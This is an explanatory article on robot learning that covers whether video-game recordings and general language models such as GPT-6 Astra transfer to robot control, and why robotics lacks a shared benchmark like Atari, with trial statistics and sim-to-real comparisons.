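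Goldberg had calculated that, at the 2025 rate, collecting as much data as a chatbot uses would take 100,000 years. An eleven-fold increase in less than a year makes that a poor forecast. Four more such increases would close the gap, although one increase doesn't establish a trend. Robots also may not need as much data as chatbots, particularly when they start from models already trained on internet data. Still, Goldberg's target is nearly 9,000 times the size of Xiaomi's collection, so he was right that there is a shortage.

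He proposes combining learning with conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough for paid work, then training them further on the data they collect. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data this way while sorting more than 100 million packages. That exceeds Xiaomi's total but covers a much narrower range of tasks. Household robots would collect more varied data, and Memo's 1,860 garments are a small start, but a robot must first be useful enough for people to keep it at home.

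## Does training on video games or general data help a model control robots?

Recordings of robots are scarce, but people play video games for billions of hours a year, and software can log every key they press along with the picture on the screen. A game recording therefore has the same form as a robot demonstration, a series of observations paired with actions. Several groups have trained models on such recordings, hoping the models will then learn to control robots more easily. This is the most direct way games could help, because the robot would use weights learned from game recordings.

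To properly test whether training on games helps a model control robots, researchers need two copies of the model that differ only in whether they were trained on games. They then train both copies on the same robot demonstrations and compare how well each controls a robot.

### One network for games and blocks

DeepMind's Gato (2022) was an early attempt to train one network to both play games and control robots. It used a single set of weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack coloured blocks with a real robot arm. It learned by imitation, from recordings of hundreds of tasks.

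On the real arm, Gato stacked unfamiliar shapes in about half of its attempts, roughly as often as a network trained only for stacking. So Gato could still control the robot despite also being trained on hundreds of other tasks. But the two networks differed in design as well as in data, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the games helped, hurt or made no difference.

### Keyboard and mouse

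In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) made the comparison missing from Gato's stacking tests. In a month, 14 people recorded 335 hours of play across 31 games, including Minecraft, Grand Theft Auto V and the farming game Stardew Valley. DROID, a robot dataset of similar size, took 50 people at 13 institutions a year to collect.

YouTube has far more footage of games, but most videos don't show which keys the players pressed. Choi and colleagues trained a network called an *inverse dynamics model* to work this out. A policy has to choose an action from what came before it, but an inverse dynamics model can also use what happened next. This makes the problem much easier, since the view turns only after the player moves the mouse. The network got 73% of key presses right when it was given the next tenth of a second of video, and 39% when it wasn't. They used it to label 1,055 hours of YouTube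 videos. Many of the labels must be wrong, because the network got only 48% and 28% of key presses right on two games it had not trained on.

They then took a small model already trained on images and text, and trained one copy to predict the actions in 259 hours of the human recordings. They trained a second copy on the YouTube videos as well, and gave a third no game training. Finally, they trained all three on the robot tasks. The table gives their success rates.

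| Test | No game data | Human recordings | Human recordings and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, simulated arm | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| LIBERO, long tasks only | 54.2% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
| Meta-World, simulated arm | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| CANVAS, simulated navigation | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Picking up a cube, real arm | 70% | 80% | 80% |

Almost all the gain on LIBERO came from the long tasks, one of its four task groups. On the other three, the copy trained without game data already succeeded more than 93% of the time. The YouTube videos helped with navigation but lowered the LIBERO score. Choi and colleagues suggest that manipulation needs precisely recorded actions, while rough labels are good enough for navigation because it depends more on planning.

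The real arm, a cheap one called the SO101, had to pick up a blue cube and put it in a white box. All three copies learned from the same 208 demonstrations. The copy without game data succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, and the other two each succeeded in 24. Choi and colleagues say this confirms that the training transfers to real hardware, but a difference of three attempts in 30 could easily be luck. The simulated results are much stronger evidence.

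Even those results don't show that games in particular were responsible, because the copy trained without games had not been trained to predict actions before the robot demonstrations. Recordings of people using office software, or of another robot, might have helped just as much. OpenVLA-OFT, a model seven times as large that was first trained on robot data, scored 97.1% on LIBERO, about the same as the best copy trained on games. If game recordings can replace robot recordings even on some tasks, their low cost makes them attractive.

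### Larger collections of play

Later projects have collected much more game data. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, trained a model on 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos, about 30 times as much as D2E used. Their software also extracted the players' actions from the videos, and the model learned to copy them. NitroGen can fight in 3D action games, make precise movements in 2D platform games and explore worlds generated by a program. The researchers, most of them at Nvidia, released it to advance work on embodied agents in general, but these abilities are all in games.

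DeepMind's SIMA 2, which Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) call an embodied agent for virtual worlds, also acts in 3D games. It builds on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and follows instructions by pressing keys and moving a mouse. DeepMind hopes that skills such as navigation and tool use will later be useful to robots. But in a game, an agent can usually pick up a cup by standing near it and pressing a key. It practices deciding to fetch the cup and walking to it, but not gripping it.

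General Intuition, a company that grew out of Medal, a service for sharing video game clips, raised about $134 million in October 2025 to train agents on such clips. It planned to start with games and search-and-rescue drones. It argued that because people already steer many drones and robot arms with game controllers, a model that has learned to use a controller might be able to steer them too. That is plausible for a drone, whose controls work much like those of a flying game, but less plausible for an arm that has to fit a key into a lock by touch. A comparison like D2E's would test whether investors' hopes are justified.

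### A general model at the controls

While these groups were collecting gameplay, general-purpose language models became able to control robots themselves. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces the idea to SayCan, a Google system from April 2022. SayCan's language model could divide a request to clean up a spill into steps such as finding a rag, but other software had to make the movements. VLAs can also produce the movements, after training on robot demonstrations. By July 2026, researchers were testing whether language models could produce them without a VLA. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) connected several language models to simulated robots and a real four-legged one, with controls ranging from motor commands to higher-level instructions.

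OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within days, an employee on its robotics team connected the model to a robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The first attempt was shaky, but Astra used camera images of each result to adjust its strokes, and the later paintings were good. The arm was the same type that Choi and colleagues had used to pick up cubes.

Tests with repeated trials are more useful than a painting, which is hard to score. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes several such tests by Robocurve, which builds tools for testing robot models. Robocurve gave Astra two real arms and three cameras, one overhead and one on each wrist. At every step, the model received the camera images and the state of the arms, then output a position and orientation for each gripper and whether to open or close it. Ordinary control software worked out how to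 turn the joints.

Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, did so in 8. But Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 trials. It found the piece, gripped its knob and carried it to the slot, but usually failed in the last few millimetres. HIL-SERL, which learns from an operator's corrections, had learned to insert a memory card without failing. The two tasks aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that practice on the robot is still valuable when parts have to fit together.

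How the model controls the robot also matters a lot. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tried three ways of having Astra control a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. In the first, Astra wrote a conventional program that located the objects, built a 3D model of the scene and planned a path. In the second, it chose from a list of ready-made movements described in words. In the third, it looked at the camera images and steered the arm itself.

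| Task on physical arms | How Astra was used | Successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Block into bowl (Robocurve) | Steered the arms | 19 |
| Puzzle piece into slot (Robocurve) | Steered the arms | 2 |
| One object, one container (Toropov) | Wrote a control program | 12 |
| One object, one container (Toropov) | Chose ready-made movements | 5 |
| Named object, correct container (Toropov) | Wrote a control program | 6 |
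| Named object, correct container (Toropov) | Steered the arm | 18 |

The control program failed almost every time on objects with unusual shapes, such as clamps, because whoever writes it has to anticipate each case. Astra could choose where to hold a clamp based on its appearance. However, Toropov estimates that one engineer with a model's help can now build the control program in a couple of evenings, where several engineers used to need months.

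Astra also did well against models built for robots. Williams reports that it was briefly first on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of Physical Intelligence's π0.5. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises an Nvidia study in which an agent running Astra succeeded at 74.8% of a set of simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 51.0% for specialised robot models. O'Shei, a technology writer, cautions that scores in simulation often don't carry over to real machines.

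Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, says that in Robocurve's earlier work another company's model, Claude Fable 5, could already do simple tasks with real arms and sometimes did better than the best openly available VLAs. The ability therefore did not appear all at once with Astra. It was still unreliable, though, and the slightly newer Fable 5.1 succeeded in 8 of 20 trials.

### Seconds between movements

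Astra has to stop for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, which Williams considers far too slow for most robot tasks. The tests so far resemble turn-based games in that nothing important changes while the model computes. For example, a block on a table stays where it is.

In one experiment, Astra commanded the joints of a simulated four-legged robot 50 times per simulated second, as a small network trained by reinforcement learning would. According to 机器之心, the simulation had to pause for every call to the model, and 250 calls produced about five seconds of walking. A real robot can't pause between commands, so it would have fallen over before the second one arrived.

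Engineers can work around this by using Astra to choose where the hand should go and fast local software to move the joints and keep the robot upright. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that a robot would probably need a small model on board anyway, because Astra is too large to run there and the internet connection may fail. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thought it quite possible that one large model would eventually do both the reasoning and the movement.

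The pauses also cost money. Toropov's episodes cost about $5 each. Playground, a company that ranks robot-control models, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots. Including failed attempts, which account for most of the total, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50, so a more reliable model would be much cheaper to use even if it were no faster.

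Playground expects reliability to improve quickly. It rates models by comparing their scores on shared benchmarks. In its ratings, the top model's odds of outscoring π0, a robot model from 2024, doubled about every five months for two years. Since September 2026, they have doubled about every five weeks. If that pace continued for a year, the best model would finish nine in ten of those hard tasks, compared with about a quarter at the older pace. The faster estimate is a weak basis for a forecast because it covers less than three months and most of the rise came from two models released eight days apart. It does show that results from early September were out of date by late November.

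### A simulated humanoid

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November, accounted for that rise. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) compares them on AA-Robotics-Sim, a test with a simulated Unitree G1 robot that has two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. In October, the company had previewed AA-Robotics, in which language models control physical robot arms in its laboratory. The November test is entirely simulated, but it adds walking, looking around and using two hands at once.

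The model practises each of ten tasks for five episodes. Its weights don't change, so it can carry over only the notes and code it writes for itself. Each task then has ten scored episodes with a new room, lighting and details, such as a different melody to play on the toy piano. Full success earns 100 points, and partial progress earns fewer.

| Model | Score | Episodes completed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
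| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra had perfect results at playing the piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. The last result is notable because the original Astra had trouble with the puzzle piece, although the simulation lacks the small errors of a real arm. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without disturbing a package.

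Household chores went much worse. The models made 90 attempts in total to load a dishwasher and got only five dishes into the rack. In the laundry task, the robot had to move clothes from a chair to a washing machine, and no model finished an episode with even one item in the drum. Specialised robots have folded laundry in real homes, so the general models appear to be well behind at this kind of work. But simulators are least reliable with soft materials and long contact, so the failures, like the successes, may not carry over exactly to a real washing machine.

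In D2E, game recordings helped most with long tasks and navigation. The general models are also good at getting to the right place and working out what to do there. Neither kind of training has produced comparable skill at handling cloth or fitting real parts together.

### Was Astra trained on robot data?

What we can conclude about transfer from Astra's success depends on what was in its training data, and observers disagree about that. In September, 机器之心 called it a general model with no special training for robots, but gave no source. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026) quotes Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, as saying that Unitree did no training of the model, which could still get a robot to recognise a palette, change paints and wash brushes. His statement covers only Unitree, not what OpenAI had done beforehand.

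Playground believes that the leading laboratories are now training their models specifically for robots, because two models control robots better than their programming scores predict. Across 21 language models, those that were better at writing code were usually better at controlling robots too. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot-control rating is 382 points higher than this trend predicts, which on Playground's scale means about nine times the expected odds of outscoring a given rival. Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above the prediction, or about three times the odds. Scores for general intelligence explain almost none of the difference.

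Something other than programming skill must explain this gap, but it need not be robot data. The first Astra was also unusually good at making 3D models of objects such as houses and car transmissions, which gave people the idea of trying it on robots. Training in 3D design could improve a model's judgement of distance and angle without any robot data. Playground concedes that public results can't identify the cause. Its finding also concerns GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out more than two months after the version that Robocurve tested, so robot data could have been added to the training in between.

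OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra describes its skill at using computers, including filling in forms, updating customer records and testing software. These skills are relevant to robotics because looking at a screen and deciding where to click is a little like looking at a table and deciding where to move a gripper, but they don't show what else the model learned from. OpenAI was interested in robots at the time. 徐 reports that it leased a large site for robotics in March 2026 and sharply increased its hiring for robotics jobs in September. In November, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reported that the company had moved its robotics researchers to other teams as part of new thinking about how to build general-purpose robots. O'Shei describes this as a bet that robots no longer need specialised models. Neither the expansion nor the move shows that the researchers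 supplied robot data to the main models, though they could have done so before or after the move.

If Astra had no robot data, its 19 successes with the block would be strong evidence of transfer. Text, images, code and computer use would have been enough to teach a model to steer an arm it had never controlled, and robots would probably improve whenever general models do. The shortage of robot data that worries Goldberg would then matter mainly for tasks that depend on touch and precise contact. If OpenAI trained Astra on many robot recordings, it would be closer to a very large VLA. Its results would still be useful to anyone with a robot arm, but they would be much weaker evidence on whether general data can replace demonstrations.

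These results don't show how much games contributed. A general model may have learned from gameplay videos along with everything else, and only its developer could train a second copy without them. Choi and colleagues did this with a one-billion-parameter model. Repeating the experiment with a model the size of Astra would cost far more, but a laboratory could first use smaller models to see whether the benefit of games grows or disappears as the amount of other data increases.

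## Why has robotics had no benchmark as widely shared as Atari?

GPT-6 Astra did well in two companies' tests with real robot arms, but the companies used different arms, objects and controls, so nobody can tell which result is better. Two laboratories can compare their scores on the same Atari game because the emulator behaves identically in both and counts the points.

### One policy, many results

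*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that one policy's success rate could change from 0% to 100% between test sessions with the same task and props. The person who puts the objects back after each trial is part of the cause.

The researchers compared three kinds of tester on two tasks. Experienced testers, who had collected the training demonstrations, tried to reproduce the same range of starting positions. Newcomers, who had read only the task description, got less stable results. The model's developers got better results than either group. They noticed where the robot tended to succeed and placed the box there, though the placements looked random.

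Other differences are harder to control. Daylight changes, cameras drift out of position, and no two robots are quite the same.

### How many trials are enough?

Even under perfectly controlled conditions, a few trials say little about a policy's true success rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives the formula for the Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the range of plausible rates:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

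Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 18 successes in 20 trials, p is 0.9 and the interval is (0.996 ± 0.163) / 1.192, or 70% to 97%. The interval narrows slowly as the number of trials increases.

| Successes | Trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 18 | 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 90 | 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 450 | 500 | 87% to 92% |
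| 1,800 | 2,000 | 89% to 91% |

Twenty trials can still reveal a large difference. In Robocurve's block test, Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, which gives a confidence interval of 76% to 99% for its success rate. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 8 of 20, which gives an interval of 22% to 61%, so Astra was almost certainly better at that task.

Small differences need far more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each policy needs about this many:

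n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For true rates of 90% and 95%, this is 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 trials of each policy. If a trial and its reset take two minutes, the comparison needs about 29 hours of robot time. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives about 356 trials per policy for telling 60% from 70%. It adds that trials with the same operator or setup may not be independent, which would require even more trials.

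Researchers often run far fewer trials. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, a gap of about 19 percentage points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that with an 18-point gap after 20 trials each, there is still more than a one-in-ten chance that the lower-scoring policy is actually better.

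Researchers can run fewer trials by giving partial credit and by checking results as they arrive, using a test designed for early stopping. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines the two methods. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a difference that took 80 trials to establish when each trial was scored as a success or failure, but only 18 with graded scores.

### Thirty years of robot soccer

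Competitions avoid some of these problems by bringing the robots to one place. RoboCup began in 1997, the year Deep Blue won at chess. Its founders wanted a challenge that required a body as well as a mind, and they set a goal for a team of humanoid robots to beat the human world champions at soccer by 2050.

RoboCup's first humanoid contest, in 2002, had limited challenges instead of a full game. The RoboCup Federation's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) reports that two humanoid teams first played 11 against 11 on July 5, 2026, when B-Human, from Bremen, beat HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, 4–0. B-Human also won the middle size division that year, and Wuhan University's Invic won the small division, according to AIhub's *#RoboCup2026* (2026). Tsinghua University kept its title in the large division with a 6–2 win in the final (Tsinghua University, 2026).

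All three champions used robots from one Beijing company (The Next Web, *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they’re coming for the human World Cup*, 2026). The company, Booster Robotics (2026), says that 38 of the 59 teams used its robots. Similar hardware makes the matches a better test of software than they used to be.

Goals in robot soccer give a clear score, but they measure a team only against that day's opponent. Researchers can rerun an old Go program at any time, but to rerun a RoboCup team from 2016 they would need its 2016 robots in working order. Rules also differ between contests. In August 2026, B-Human won two contests with slightly different rules at the World Humanoid Robot Games, according to DFKI's *Double victory in Beijing* (2026). A win also doesn't show whether the team's learning algorithm, vision or strategy was responsible.

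### Learning algorithms on three real robots

Atari researchers usually compare algorithms that learn each game from scratch. Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018) compared algorithms that learn from scratch on physical machines in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots*. They designed two tasks for each of three commercial products: an industrial arm, a single motor, and a wheeled robot based on a vacuum cleaner.

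One task was a physical version of Reacher, a simulated task from OpenAI Gym in which an arm moves its fingertip to a target. If d is the remaining distance in metres, the reward at each step, before scaling for the length of the step, is

reward = −d + exp(−100d²)

At 30 centimetres from the target the reward is −0.30, at 10 centimetres it is 0.27, and at one centimetre it is 0.98. The second term matters only near the target, so it encourages precision. Software can calculate d from the arm's joint angles, so nobody has to judge the result or put an object back.

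The researchers ran four standard algorithms, including PPO and TRPO, in more than 450 experiments that took over 950 hours. On two tasks, they tried each algorithm with 30 randomly chosen combinations of settings. Performance ranged from good to no learning, and the settings could matter much more than the algorithm. The ranking of the algorithms also changed between tasks. But settings that worked on one robot tended to work on the other, so they were a reasonable starting point.

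Hand-written controllers beat the learned policies overall, by a large margin on some tasks. Learning was more competitive at docking the wheeled robot with its charging station, a task that is hard to script. The industrial arm ran for days without help, but the motor often overheated with one algorithm, and people had to untangle the wheeled robots' cables.

Mahmood and colleagues published their code, but another laboratory would still have to buy the robots to run the benchmark. None of its six tasks involved handling an object, so it also left out most of what makes manipulation difficult.

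### Robots that other people can use

Remote access lets researchers use a robot without buying one. *OffWorld Gym* offered free remote access for reinforcement learning, and RoboChallenge now offers access to ten robot systems of four types. Like AA-Robotics, RoboChallenge tests models that have already finished training, so it does not measure how well an algorithm learns on the robot.

RoboChallenge's first benchmark has 30 tasks on or around a table. To reduce the tester's effect on the results, software overlays a reference image of the scene on the live camera view, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. Yakefu and colleagues found this more consistent than relying on experienced testers.

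In October 2025, the best policy that handled all of a robot's tasks succeeded 18% of the time. By June 2026, the figure was 45%, according to *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026). A fixed set of tasks makes such progress visible. But users run the policies on their own computers, so the organisers can't verify which model is in control, or even whether a person is helping.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared robot policies without making every laboratory the same. Evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot arm but chose their own scenes and tasks. For each comparison, they ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which was which, then recorded how far each got with the task and which they preferred.

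A statistical model turns these preferences into a ranking. In its simplest form, each policy has an ability θ, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

A policy that is one unit better should win 73% of comparisons. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to account for task difficulty, because we learn little about which of two policies is better when both fail at an impossible task.

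RoboArena's evaluators made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. As a check, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 trials in total. The ranking from the pairwise comparisons matched the full results better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. This check somewhat favours RoboArena, because its ranking and the full results came from the same tasks. The freedom RoboArena gives evaluators also makes it hard to find out why a policy fails, since they rarely change just one condition at a time.

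In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran similar comparisons on a much larger scale, completing 5,699 in 41 days at 124 sites, including homes, libraries and factories. They hired up to 30 full-time operators because volunteers are hard to keep. On average, about 1,100 comparisons put 90% of model pairs in their final order, but reaching 95% took about 4,800. On the cheap SO-101 arm, rankings from two separate halves of the sites agreed on only 59% of model pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

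The researchers also gave five policies the same 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, with five tasks for each type of robot. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 came first on two types of robot but fourth on a humanoid, where no policy completed any task. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.24 across the four types of robot, while four random rankings would average 0.25. Each type of robot had different tasks, so the robots' bodies may not be why the rankings differed. Still, the ranking on one robot and its tasks didn't predict the ranking on another.

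### Simulated benchmarks

In simulation, as in games, researchers can run many trials quickly and reset each one exactly. OpenAI Gym's MuJoCo tasks, named after their physics simulator, include Reacher and walking bodies such as Ant. They became standard tests for continuous control, but unlike Atari games, they were designed by researchers with learning algorithms in mind.

LIBERO tests a simulated arm on 40 manipulation tasks, usually with 50 attempts at each, or 2,000 trials in total. That is enough for a narrow confidence interval, but many policies now score too high for the benchmark to distinguish them. *LangForce* (2026) notes that standard methods exceed 95% and that the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. Some apparent improvements may be due to chance. In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a modified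 model averaged 91.5% against 87.9% for the original, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A policy with a high LIBERO score can also be fragile. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven things, including the camera angle, the lighting, the robot's starting position and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes could reduce success from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instruction had little effect, apparently because the models tended to ignore instructions. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that models with scores above 90% nearly collapsed when objects moved or the task changed slightly.

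Newer results are better. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0.5 scores 84.6% across all the LIBERO-Plus changes. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without further training. These averages combine mild and severe changes, so a particular change could still cause a much larger drop. The LIBERO gains from training on game recordings would be more convincing if they also appeared on LIBERO-Plus.

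BEHAVIOR simulates longer household activities that combine moving around with handling objects. Its *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks policies by the share of sub-goals they complete, so a robot that does most of a chore gets partial credit. The simulator can check each sub-goal exactly, which would be much harder in a real kitchen.

### Do simulated rankings hold on real robots?

A simulator can be useful even if its scores are wrong, as long as it ranks policies correctly. SIMPLER, introduced in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), recreates real robot tests in software. Researchers usually check such simulators with two correlations between simulated and real scores. Pearson's measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their order. Both are 1 for a perfect relationship and near 0 for none.

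Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the policies, so it can give a minor ranking mistake and a serious one the same score. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time on a real robot. The correlation is 0.5 whether the simulator swaps the first two or the last two. SIMPLER therefore proposed the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, this metric takes the largest real gap in success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranked in the wrong order, then averages these gaps over all policies. It is 0.133 if the simulator swaps the first two and 0.033 if it swaps the last two.

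*AutoEval* (2025) found that SIMPLER's accuracy depended on the policy. One policy did very badly at putting an eggplant in a simulated sink but often succeeded with a real one. *PolaRiS* (2025), which introduced a successor, points out that SIMPLER also can't test policies that use a camera on the robot's wrist.

Later simulators appear to do much better in their own developers' tests, as in *WorldComposer* (2026), *DREAM* (2026), *SO-101 Bench* (2026) and *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026). *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a learned world model instead of ordinary physics and compares its ranking with RoboArena's. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators on the same real tasks.

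| Simulator | Compared by | Policies | Match with real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldComposer | Its developers | 4 | Pearson 0.91 |
| DREAM | Its developers | 3 | Pearson 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks |
| RoboWorld | Its developers | 8 | Pearson 0.989, Spearman 0.970 |
| SO-101 Bench | Its developers | 5 | Spearman 1.00 |
| YUBI-Real2Sim | Its developers | 2 | Same order in 8 of 9 comparisons |
| REALM | Other researchers | 5 | Spearman 0.70 |
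| VLA-Arena | Other researchers | 5 | Spearman 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | Other researchers | 5 | Spearman 0.40 |

The lower figures are averages over several kinds of change, such as new lighting or new objects. Each task and condition had only five real trials, so some of the disagreement may come from noise in the real results. REALM's correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875 when the policies were briefly trained there before the test.

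Some of the high figures are also weak evidence. Three policies can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would be perfect one time in six. RoboWorld's result with eight policies is much harder to get by luck. The scores can also be wrong when the order is right. YUBI-Real2Sim's success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average.

Checking a simulator requires the real trials it is supposed to replace. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) made this check for only one task because accurately recreating all its scenes would have been difficult. *RoboDojo* (2026) pairs its simulation with 18 tasks on real robots, but each policy gets only ten trials per task. Even if simulated and real results matched for earlier policies, they may not match for a new kind of policy, which could exploit or suffer from different errors in the simulator.

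### Atari's advantages

Atari combined variety and independent authorship with low cost and an automatic score. The robot benchmarks each have only some of these properties.

| Benchmark | Cost to a new user | Variety | Who chooses the tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | A computer | Dozens of games | Game companies | Points from the game |
| RoboCup | A team of robots | One sport | Organisers | Goals against an opponent |
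| Mahmood and colleagues | Commercial robots | Six simple tasks | Researchers | Calculated from sensors |
| RoboChallenge | Remote access | 30 table tasks | Organisers | Stages marked by a tester |
| RoboArena | Robot time or sponsored tests | Hundreds of tasks | Evaluators | Human preference and progress |
| MuJoCo tasks and LIBERO | A computer | Simulated bodies, or 40 arm tasks | Researchers | Exact |
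| BEHAVIOR | A computer | Household activities | Researchers | Share of sub-goals |

A physically realistic benchmark can be independently authored, since evaluators who didn't build a policy can choose its tasks. Realism makes a clear score difficult only for some tasks. Sensors can measure the distance to a target, but people usually have to judge folded laundry, and hiding the policies' names removes only some of the judges' bias.

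Ease of testing is the hardest property to keep. Every physical trial takes robot time, and usually a person's time too. AutoEval cut the human time by more than 99% by automating tests on a real robot, but the robot still runs at normal speed. Variety adds more work, because a result from one kitchen has to be repeated in many others, and no two kitchens will match the way two copies of an emulator do. The inexpensive Physical Atari robot avoids this extra work because all the variety is on a screen, but the only object it handles is a joystick.
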